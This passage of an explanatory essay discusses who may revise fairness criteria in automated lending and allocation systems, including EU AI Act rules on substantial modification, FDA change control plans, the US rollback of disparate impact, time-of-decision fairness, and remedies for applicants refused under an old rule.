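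A simpler precaution is to stop rewarding the lender for receiving few complaints. A regulator could still use complaints to choose which decisions to investigate, and check whether the decisions had changed before treating a fall in complaints as an improvement. In the example of the letters, the regulator would find that complaints had halved while the lender was still refusing the same carers.

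## Who may revise a criterion, and what is owed to people judged under the old one

Revising a criterion requires someone with the authority to change it. A regulator can order a lender to stop refusing carers only if the law gives the regulator that power. Otherwise the lender may keep its criterion, and the carers can only complain or borrow elsewhere. Even after a revision, people the lender refused under the old criterion gain nothing unless somebody reopens their cases.

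### Who could decide

An elected legislature has the strongest claim to decide what fairness requires in general, because voters can replace its members and it answers to people who never applied for a loan as well as to those who did. But legislatures are slow, few of their members could choose a sensible tolerance, and a majority can turn against a minority, as in the country that came to favour a cap on loans to group B. Courts can also force a revision, as in *Test-Achats*, but only when somebody brings a case.

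A regulator knows the subject and can act within months, but its view may change with the government that appoints its leaders, even while the statute stays the same. This happened in US lending in 2026.

The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system, sees problems first and can change a threshold in an afternoon. But it also pays for fairness, as the lender does with each of the eight extra loans in group B, so it has a reason to prefer the cheapest criterion.

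The people affected by a criterion know things that nobody else does. In Amsterdam, a council of welfare recipients raised an objection that no error rate would have shown. But the people affected rarely all want the same thing. On a kidney waiting list, a rule that moves one patient up moves another down. An open invitation to take part also doesn't ensure that they have the main say. In the kidney case, people took part by comparing patients, and most of them were hospital professionals.

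The last candidate is the system itself. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self Adaptive Systems* (2026) proposes software that would elicit people's ethical preferences while it runs, revise them as people and situations change, and negotiate the trade-offs between them. Fixed legal and safety rules would limit the negotiation. Such a system could respond faster than a committee. But nobody can hold software to account for a decision, and a system that had learned to reduce complaints might drift towards whatever applicants had stopped objecting to. The fixed rules would not prevent that if the resulting criterion were legal.

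Whether a revision corrects, reweights or replaces a criterion is a poor guide to how much the revision matters. The change to US lung allocation was only a reweighting, yet it made nearness to the donor count for far more than before. This is a weakness of dividing authority by the depth of the revision, so that software could make corrections, regulators could reweight criteria, and only a legislature could replace them.

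### Which changes need a person

Farahani and colleagues, who designed the adaptive supermarket, argue that bringing people in for every change in fairness requirements is "not practical or cost-effective". This argument is strong for corrections if they are frequent, but weak for replacing a criterion if that happens rarely. Suppose a bank runs 50 models, and its monitors recommend one adjustment to each model every week. A committee couldn't handle the resulting 2,600 adjustments a year. But the bank might consider changing a criterion only twice a year, and a committee could easily meet for that.

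FAIR ("fairness adaptation through AI-augmented responsiveness"), a design theory from September 2026, gives people a larger role. It starts from the idea that tensions between views of fairness persist because an organisation's choices about data, models and oversight depend on one another and interact with laws and social norms. A single repair won't remove these tensions, so FAIR uses a repeating cycle in which software agents monitor decisions to surface tensions and refine the system to resolve them. People set the objectives, settle the trade-offs and oversee the work.

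The agents can refine the data, the model or the final decision. Suppose they find that the lender is approving fewer carers. They could record the reasons for gaps in earnings, retrain the model so that errors about carers count for more, or lower the threshold for carers. Each option disadvantages different people, so a person has to judge between them.

FAIR also sets rules for all of an organisation's systems. Some procedures are standard everywhere, each team makes some choices of its own, and how much the software can decide without human control depends on the risk of the task. For example, a bank might let the agents decide which customers see an advertisement for a savings account, but require a committee to approve every change to mortgage decisions.

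In both designs, people supply the objectives and software makes the routine adjustments. The supermarket's software also settles conflicts and can miss some. Under FAIR, a person would settle the trade-off and might well notice what the software had missed.

FAIR leaves most of the authority with the operator. Affected people give structured feedback to support the design but have no vote, so a bank could complete every cycle and still pursue an objective that the applicants it turned down oppose. Someone also has to assign each task to a risk tier, and a bank that wants less oversight has a reason to call a task low-risk.

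### What EU law counts as a new system

Under the EU's AI Act, many systems that assess credit or job applicants count as high-risk. Before such a system goes on the market or into use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. If somebody later makes a "substantial modification", the result counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

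*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The report is from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

Systems that keep learning after release change constantly, so the Act makes an exception for them. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to such a system's algorithm and performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the conformity assessment. The provider of a lender's system might declare that the minimum approval ratio will move between 0.75 and 0.9 according to an annual survey. Raising the ratio to 0.95, or switching to equal predictive value, would fall outside that declaration and might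 require a new assessment.

Many revisions fall between these cases. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer's personnel department uses settings the vendor provides to change how the software weights candidates' scores and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may change. CERRE wants official guidelines to settle such cases, and in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing them.

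Whether a change counts as a substantial modification affects who can revise a criterion in practice. A customer that makes such a change legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, so a retailer that wants fairer hiring may leave the settings alone. CERRE also points out that vendors choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A vendor that declares a narrow range of changes leaves its customers little room to revise the criterion without a new assessment.

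Even an update within the declared range can disturb other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, hospital software estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to a ward alarm, which monitors high-risk patients more closely. An update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm may then perform worse because nobody tested it with the new scores. A revised credit score could similarly affect a landlord who uses it to screen tenants.

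These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for systems used in areas such as credit and employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028.

Under the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already in use on the start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 can therefore keep it outside these rules as long as the design stays much the same. If adopting a new fairness criterion counts as a significant change, the lender has a legal incentive to keep the old one.

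The amendment makes correction easier, however, by letting more organisations, including those that only use high-risk systems, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity cannot measure an approval ratio between ethnic groups.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer submits a plan for the changes along with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application for each. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, as the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) explains.

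The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers devices that use AI, recommends that a plan have three parts. The right-hand column applies each part to a hypothetical lender.

| Part | What it covers for a device | What it could cover for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | The minimum approval ratio may move between 0.75 and 0.9 |
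| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release updates | The ratio moves only after two surveys in a row agree, and at least 75% of approved borrowers in each group must repay |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how to reduce the risks | Who would gain or lose loans at each ratio |

With 60 approvals in group A, this lender could raise the ratio from 0.8 to 0.88 by approving 53 people in group B. Of those 53, 40 repay, which is just over 75%. At a ratio of 0.9, it would approve 54 people in B and the share who repay would drop to 74%, so the plan would not cover that change even though 0.9 is within the range.

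The FDA's guidance, updated in August 2025, explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Approving a plan for later changes suits reweighting well, because the public can argue about the range before anyone knows who will benefit from a particular number, and applicants know how far the rule can move. It suits replacement less well. The FDA approves changes that keep a device safe and effective, and that aim stays the same, but replacing a criterion changes the aim, so no test fixed in advance can show that the replacement succeeded. A plan also reflects the values of whoever approved it, and without an expiry date it could become another criterion that nobody revisits.

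### The US retreat from disparate impact

A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but harms one group more than another, as when a lender requires a minimum loan size that excludes most applicants in poorer districts. In US credit law, the rule against such practices was called the effects test. A lender could defend a practice that met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice would meet that need as well.

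NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the disparate impact test to regulations first published in 1977. On 23 April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

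In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed ending the effects test and took comments for about a month. It received roughly 64,500, according to HousingWire, but the final rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, was largely the same as the proposal. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that by then the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. The dispute over the EEOC's hiring guidelines is part of the same retreat from disparate impact.

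Supporters see the new rule as a return to the law Congress passed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) calls the older theories well-intentioned but says they often went beyond the statute's clear language. The CFPB also relies on Supreme Court case law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies that Congress, courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three previous administrations, had accepted the effects test for 50 years.

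Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states whose laws still recognise disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's interpretation.

Suppose a lender's software enforces a minimum approval ratio of 0.8, which the lender adopted because of the effects test. The case for dropping the ratio at once is that a private company should not impose its own social policy after the responsible agency has withdrawn that test. The ratio can also lead to bad loans. If the lender receives 100 applications a month from each group, the ratio adds eight loans a month in group B, or 96 a year, and with a perfect predictor all of them are bad.

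A lender might wait because courts or a later administration may restore the test. If it followed every reversal, it would approve people one year and refuse similar people the next, and it might have to defend its interim decisions under the restored test. With a real predictor, some of the 96 people refused in a year would have repaid.

A lender might also keep the ratio permanently because it considers it fair. An agency's new reading of a statute is weak evidence that the public has changed its mind, and the lender's customers in group B may still expect the old treatment. But the lender would have to defend the ratio on its merits, and it could no longer say the regulator required it.

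The best response to a new law depends on whether it forbids what the system does or only stops requiring it. According to Leung, the rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, sex or national origin to decide who is eligible for special-purpose credit programmes, which are meant for people who might otherwise not get credit. A lender whose programme uses these characteristics in this way has to change it by the rule's effective date. But the end of the effects test doesn't oblige a lender to widen the gap between groups, so the lender can take time to decide. A lender in New York should keep its protections while state law still recognises disparate impact.

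Meanwhile, the lender has good reason to keep measuring the ratio everywhere. Doing so takes few resources, and a lender that stops collecting the data can't recover the missing years if the law changes back.

### Two applicants, a month apart

Maria applies for a loan in March and Nadia in April. They have the same income and debts, and each has a two-year gap in earnings from nursing a parent. On 1 April the lender stops counting such gaps against applicants, which raises the chance of a loan for people like them from 50% to 80%. A rule that similar people must have similar chances doesn't settle whether this is fair, because it leaves open whether to compare people who apply in different months.

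Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, propose an answer. They had in mind companies that experiment with prices or other decisions in order to learn, but their definition also applies to revisions. A decision is fair at the time of decision if the person affected has no valid complaint when comparing it with any decision made up to that moment. Later decisions don't count. If higher numbers are better for applicants, the condition is

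x(i, t) ≥ x(j, t′) − s(i, j) for every t′ ≤ t

Here x(i, t) is the chance of a loan for group i in month t, and s(i, j) is how far group i's chance may fall below group j's. The allowance s(i, i) is zero, so a group's chance can rise over time but never fall.

Nadia has no complaint because her 80% chance is better than Maria's 50%. Maria had no complaint in March because nobody like her had been given a better chance by then. If the lender had instead lowered the chance from 80% to 50%, Nadia could have objected that Maria had been given a better one.

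Salem and colleagues compare this with a looser and a stricter rule. The looser rule applies the fairness criterion separately in each period. They consider this insufficient because a customer can hardly accept that a phone costs more than it did yesterday for no apparent reason. The stricter rule compares every decision with all others, past and future, which often rules out any change. They also mention pricing research that uses a sliding window, where a price must stay close to prices from the last few periods.

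In the table, the window is one month and the chance may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

| Rule | Nadia's decision must compare well with | Raising the chance from 50% to 80% | Lowering it from 80% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month separately | April's decisions | At once | At once |
| Sliding window | April's and March's | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fairness at the time of decision | All decisions up to April | At once | Never |
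| Fairness across all time | All decisions, past and future | Never | Never |

The length of the window determines how quickly the chance can rise. If each month's chance must be within 5 points of all of the previous three months, it can rise by 5 points only once every three months, so it reaches 80% in the 16th month. With a 12-month window, it reaches 80% in the 61st month. The longer window protects people who apply close together from very different treatment, but it makes carers wait five years for the full benefit of the reform.

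Fairness at the time of decision lets a lender extend a protection but not withdraw it later. This is attractive when a revision extends a protection, and it would stop a hostile campaign from lowering group B's chances. But it would also stop the lender from undoing a mistake. If the 80% turned out to include many people who could not repay, the lender would still have to keep the same approval rate.

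The ratchet also fails when a fixed supply can't meet demand. Suppose the lender can fund only 100 loans a month and currently makes 60 in A and 40 in B. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it could move to 55 and 45. It would then refuse five people in A although people just like them got loans the month before, which breaks the condition. Helping one group always breaks it when supply is fixed, so the rule is unsuitable for allocating kidneys. It fits prices and salaries better, because a company can improve the terms for one group without worsening them for another.

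A system under this rule can't go back, so it has to avoid going too far. Salem and colleagues' algorithm tests two nearby decisions to estimate which way is better and by how much, then takes its next step from the more cautious of the two. With two groups, its regret over T rounds grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best achievable even without the ratchet. With more groups, their simpler algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, these are about 100 and 460. The ratchet therefore does little harm in the long run if the best decision stays the same. The proofs assume that it does, so they don't apply to a lender whose public later wants a lower ratio.

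### Criteria with a memory

Some criteria apply to the whole history of decisions. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of distributing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries over four months. Under one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B receives 20,000 in each of the next two. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, but under the first, B is 40,000 doses behind after two months, and some of its people may fall ill while they wait.

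A long-term criterion applies only at the end, so the two plans count as equally fair. A periodic criterion applies at regular intervals, such as every month, and an anytime criterion applies after every decision. A bounded criterion applies when a stated event occurs, for instance after every million doses. All of them require memory, because the current shipment alone doesn't show who is behind. A simple solution is to store a running total for each recipient and consult it before each decision. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, used past allocations in this way to help countries progress at the same rate.

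A revised criterion can require more of a lender if it counts decisions made under the old one. Suppose 100 steady earners and 100 carers apply each year. In the first year the lender approves 80 steady earners and 50 carers, and then it adopts equal approval rates. If the new criterion applies to each year separately, the lender can meet it by approving 80 from each group from the second year on. If it applies to the total over three years, and the lender still approves 80 steady earners a year, it has to approve 95 carers in each of the next two years so that both groups reach 240 (50 + 95 + 95 = 3 × 80).

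This compensates carers as a group, but the carers refused in the first year get nothing unless they apply again. Later applicants benefit instead, and some of them get loans that equally qualified steady earners don't. In Alamdari and colleagues' examples of countries waiting for vaccines and children sharing doughnuts, those who missed out are still there to receive the next share, but most loan applicants are gone by the time the next loans are made.

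### What the lender owes Maria

If Maria was refused a loan in March, she could complain that the lender broke the rule in force at the time, for instance by misreading her file. If it did, it owes her a correction whether or not the rule changed in April. She could also complain that the rule itself was unfair. People who think the old rule was always a mistake will find this complaint stronger than people who think fairness has changed, but they still have to choose a remedy.

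Reopening her case comes closest to undoing the refusal. If the lender uses a fixed threshold and has kept its files, it can rescore everyone it refused and find exactly who would have passed. If it approves applicants at random with stated probabilities, it has to work out what second chance to give them. Last year it refused 500 of the 1,000 carers who applied, and under the new rule it would have refused 200. Giving each of the 500 a 60% chance of approval would bring the expected total to the 800 approvals implied by the new rule (500 + 0.6 × 500). Letting them reapply under the new rule, with an 80% chance, would bring it to 900. Earlier applicants would then do better overall than new ones, though some might think the delay justifies that.

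Reopening a decision works best when it still matters. A patient on a waiting list can use the time credited to her, as in the kidney reform, but someone who needed a van for a job that has since gone to another driver has little use for the loan now. Compensation is an alternative, though the lender has to estimate what the refusal cost. In the random case, the lender can't tell which 300 of the 500 lost a loan because of the old rule, but it could pay all 500 people 60% of the average loss. If a missed loan cost €1,000 on average, each person would get €600, for a total of €300,000.

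Notice is much cheaper. The lender writes to the people it refused, explains the new rule and invites them to apply again. Those who no longer want a loan can ignore the letter. But people who have moved or lost trust in the lender may not respond, and they could be the ones the refusal hurt most. The lender should also remove any mark the refusal left on Maria's credit record, or the old rule would still affect her after it was replaced.

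There are reasonable arguments for offering no remedy to people judged under the old criterion. People need decisions to become final, and many revisions adapt a rule to new circumstances without implying that the old one was wrong. Remedies also make revision more expensive. If every new criterion obliged a lender to reopen ten years of refusals, the lender would resist every reform, and future carers would be harmed as a result.

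A reasonable compromise is to notify affected people by default, and to reopen their cases when the stakes are high, the records still exist and a new decision could still help. A time limit, such as two years, would keep the cost predictable. The operator should pay compensation only if it knew of the problem and kept using the criterion, because it then had a chance to avoid the harm. These rules are easier to defend if someone sets them before the revision, when nobody knows how many people will claim.

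People who benefited from the old rule need protection too. If the lender drops the 0.8 ratio, it shouldn't call in the loans of the eight extra borrowers in B, who have made plans that depend on them. But when the supply is fixed, a remedy that moves some people up the list moves others down, so the operator should count the people who would move down before it promises anyone a remedy.

### How quickly to change the rule

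Applicants can plan only if they know which rule will apply to them. If a lender revises its criterion whenever opinion changes, Maria's result depends on the week she applies. If it announces changes in advance, people will time their applications. Carers who hear in March about the April rule will wait if they can, while anyone who expects to lose under it will hurry to apply before it takes effect. The lender can reduce this problem by judging everyone who applies during the notice period under whichever rule is better for them, if it can afford the extra loans.

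The regulator could also revise the ratio on a fixed date, such as every 1 January, using a survey that closes on 30 September. Applicants would then know the rule for a year at a time, but if people changed their minds on 1 October, the rule would not reflect it for 15 months. That delay is tolerable for a shift from 0.8 to 0.82, and it filters out some of the noise in people's answers. It would be too long if the regulator discovered that a criterion was shutting out nearly everyone who had nursed a parent, so the regulator needs an emergency power, with an expiry date like the one on the US lung rule. Corrections to a single applicant's file should not wait for January, because they don't change the rule for anyone else.
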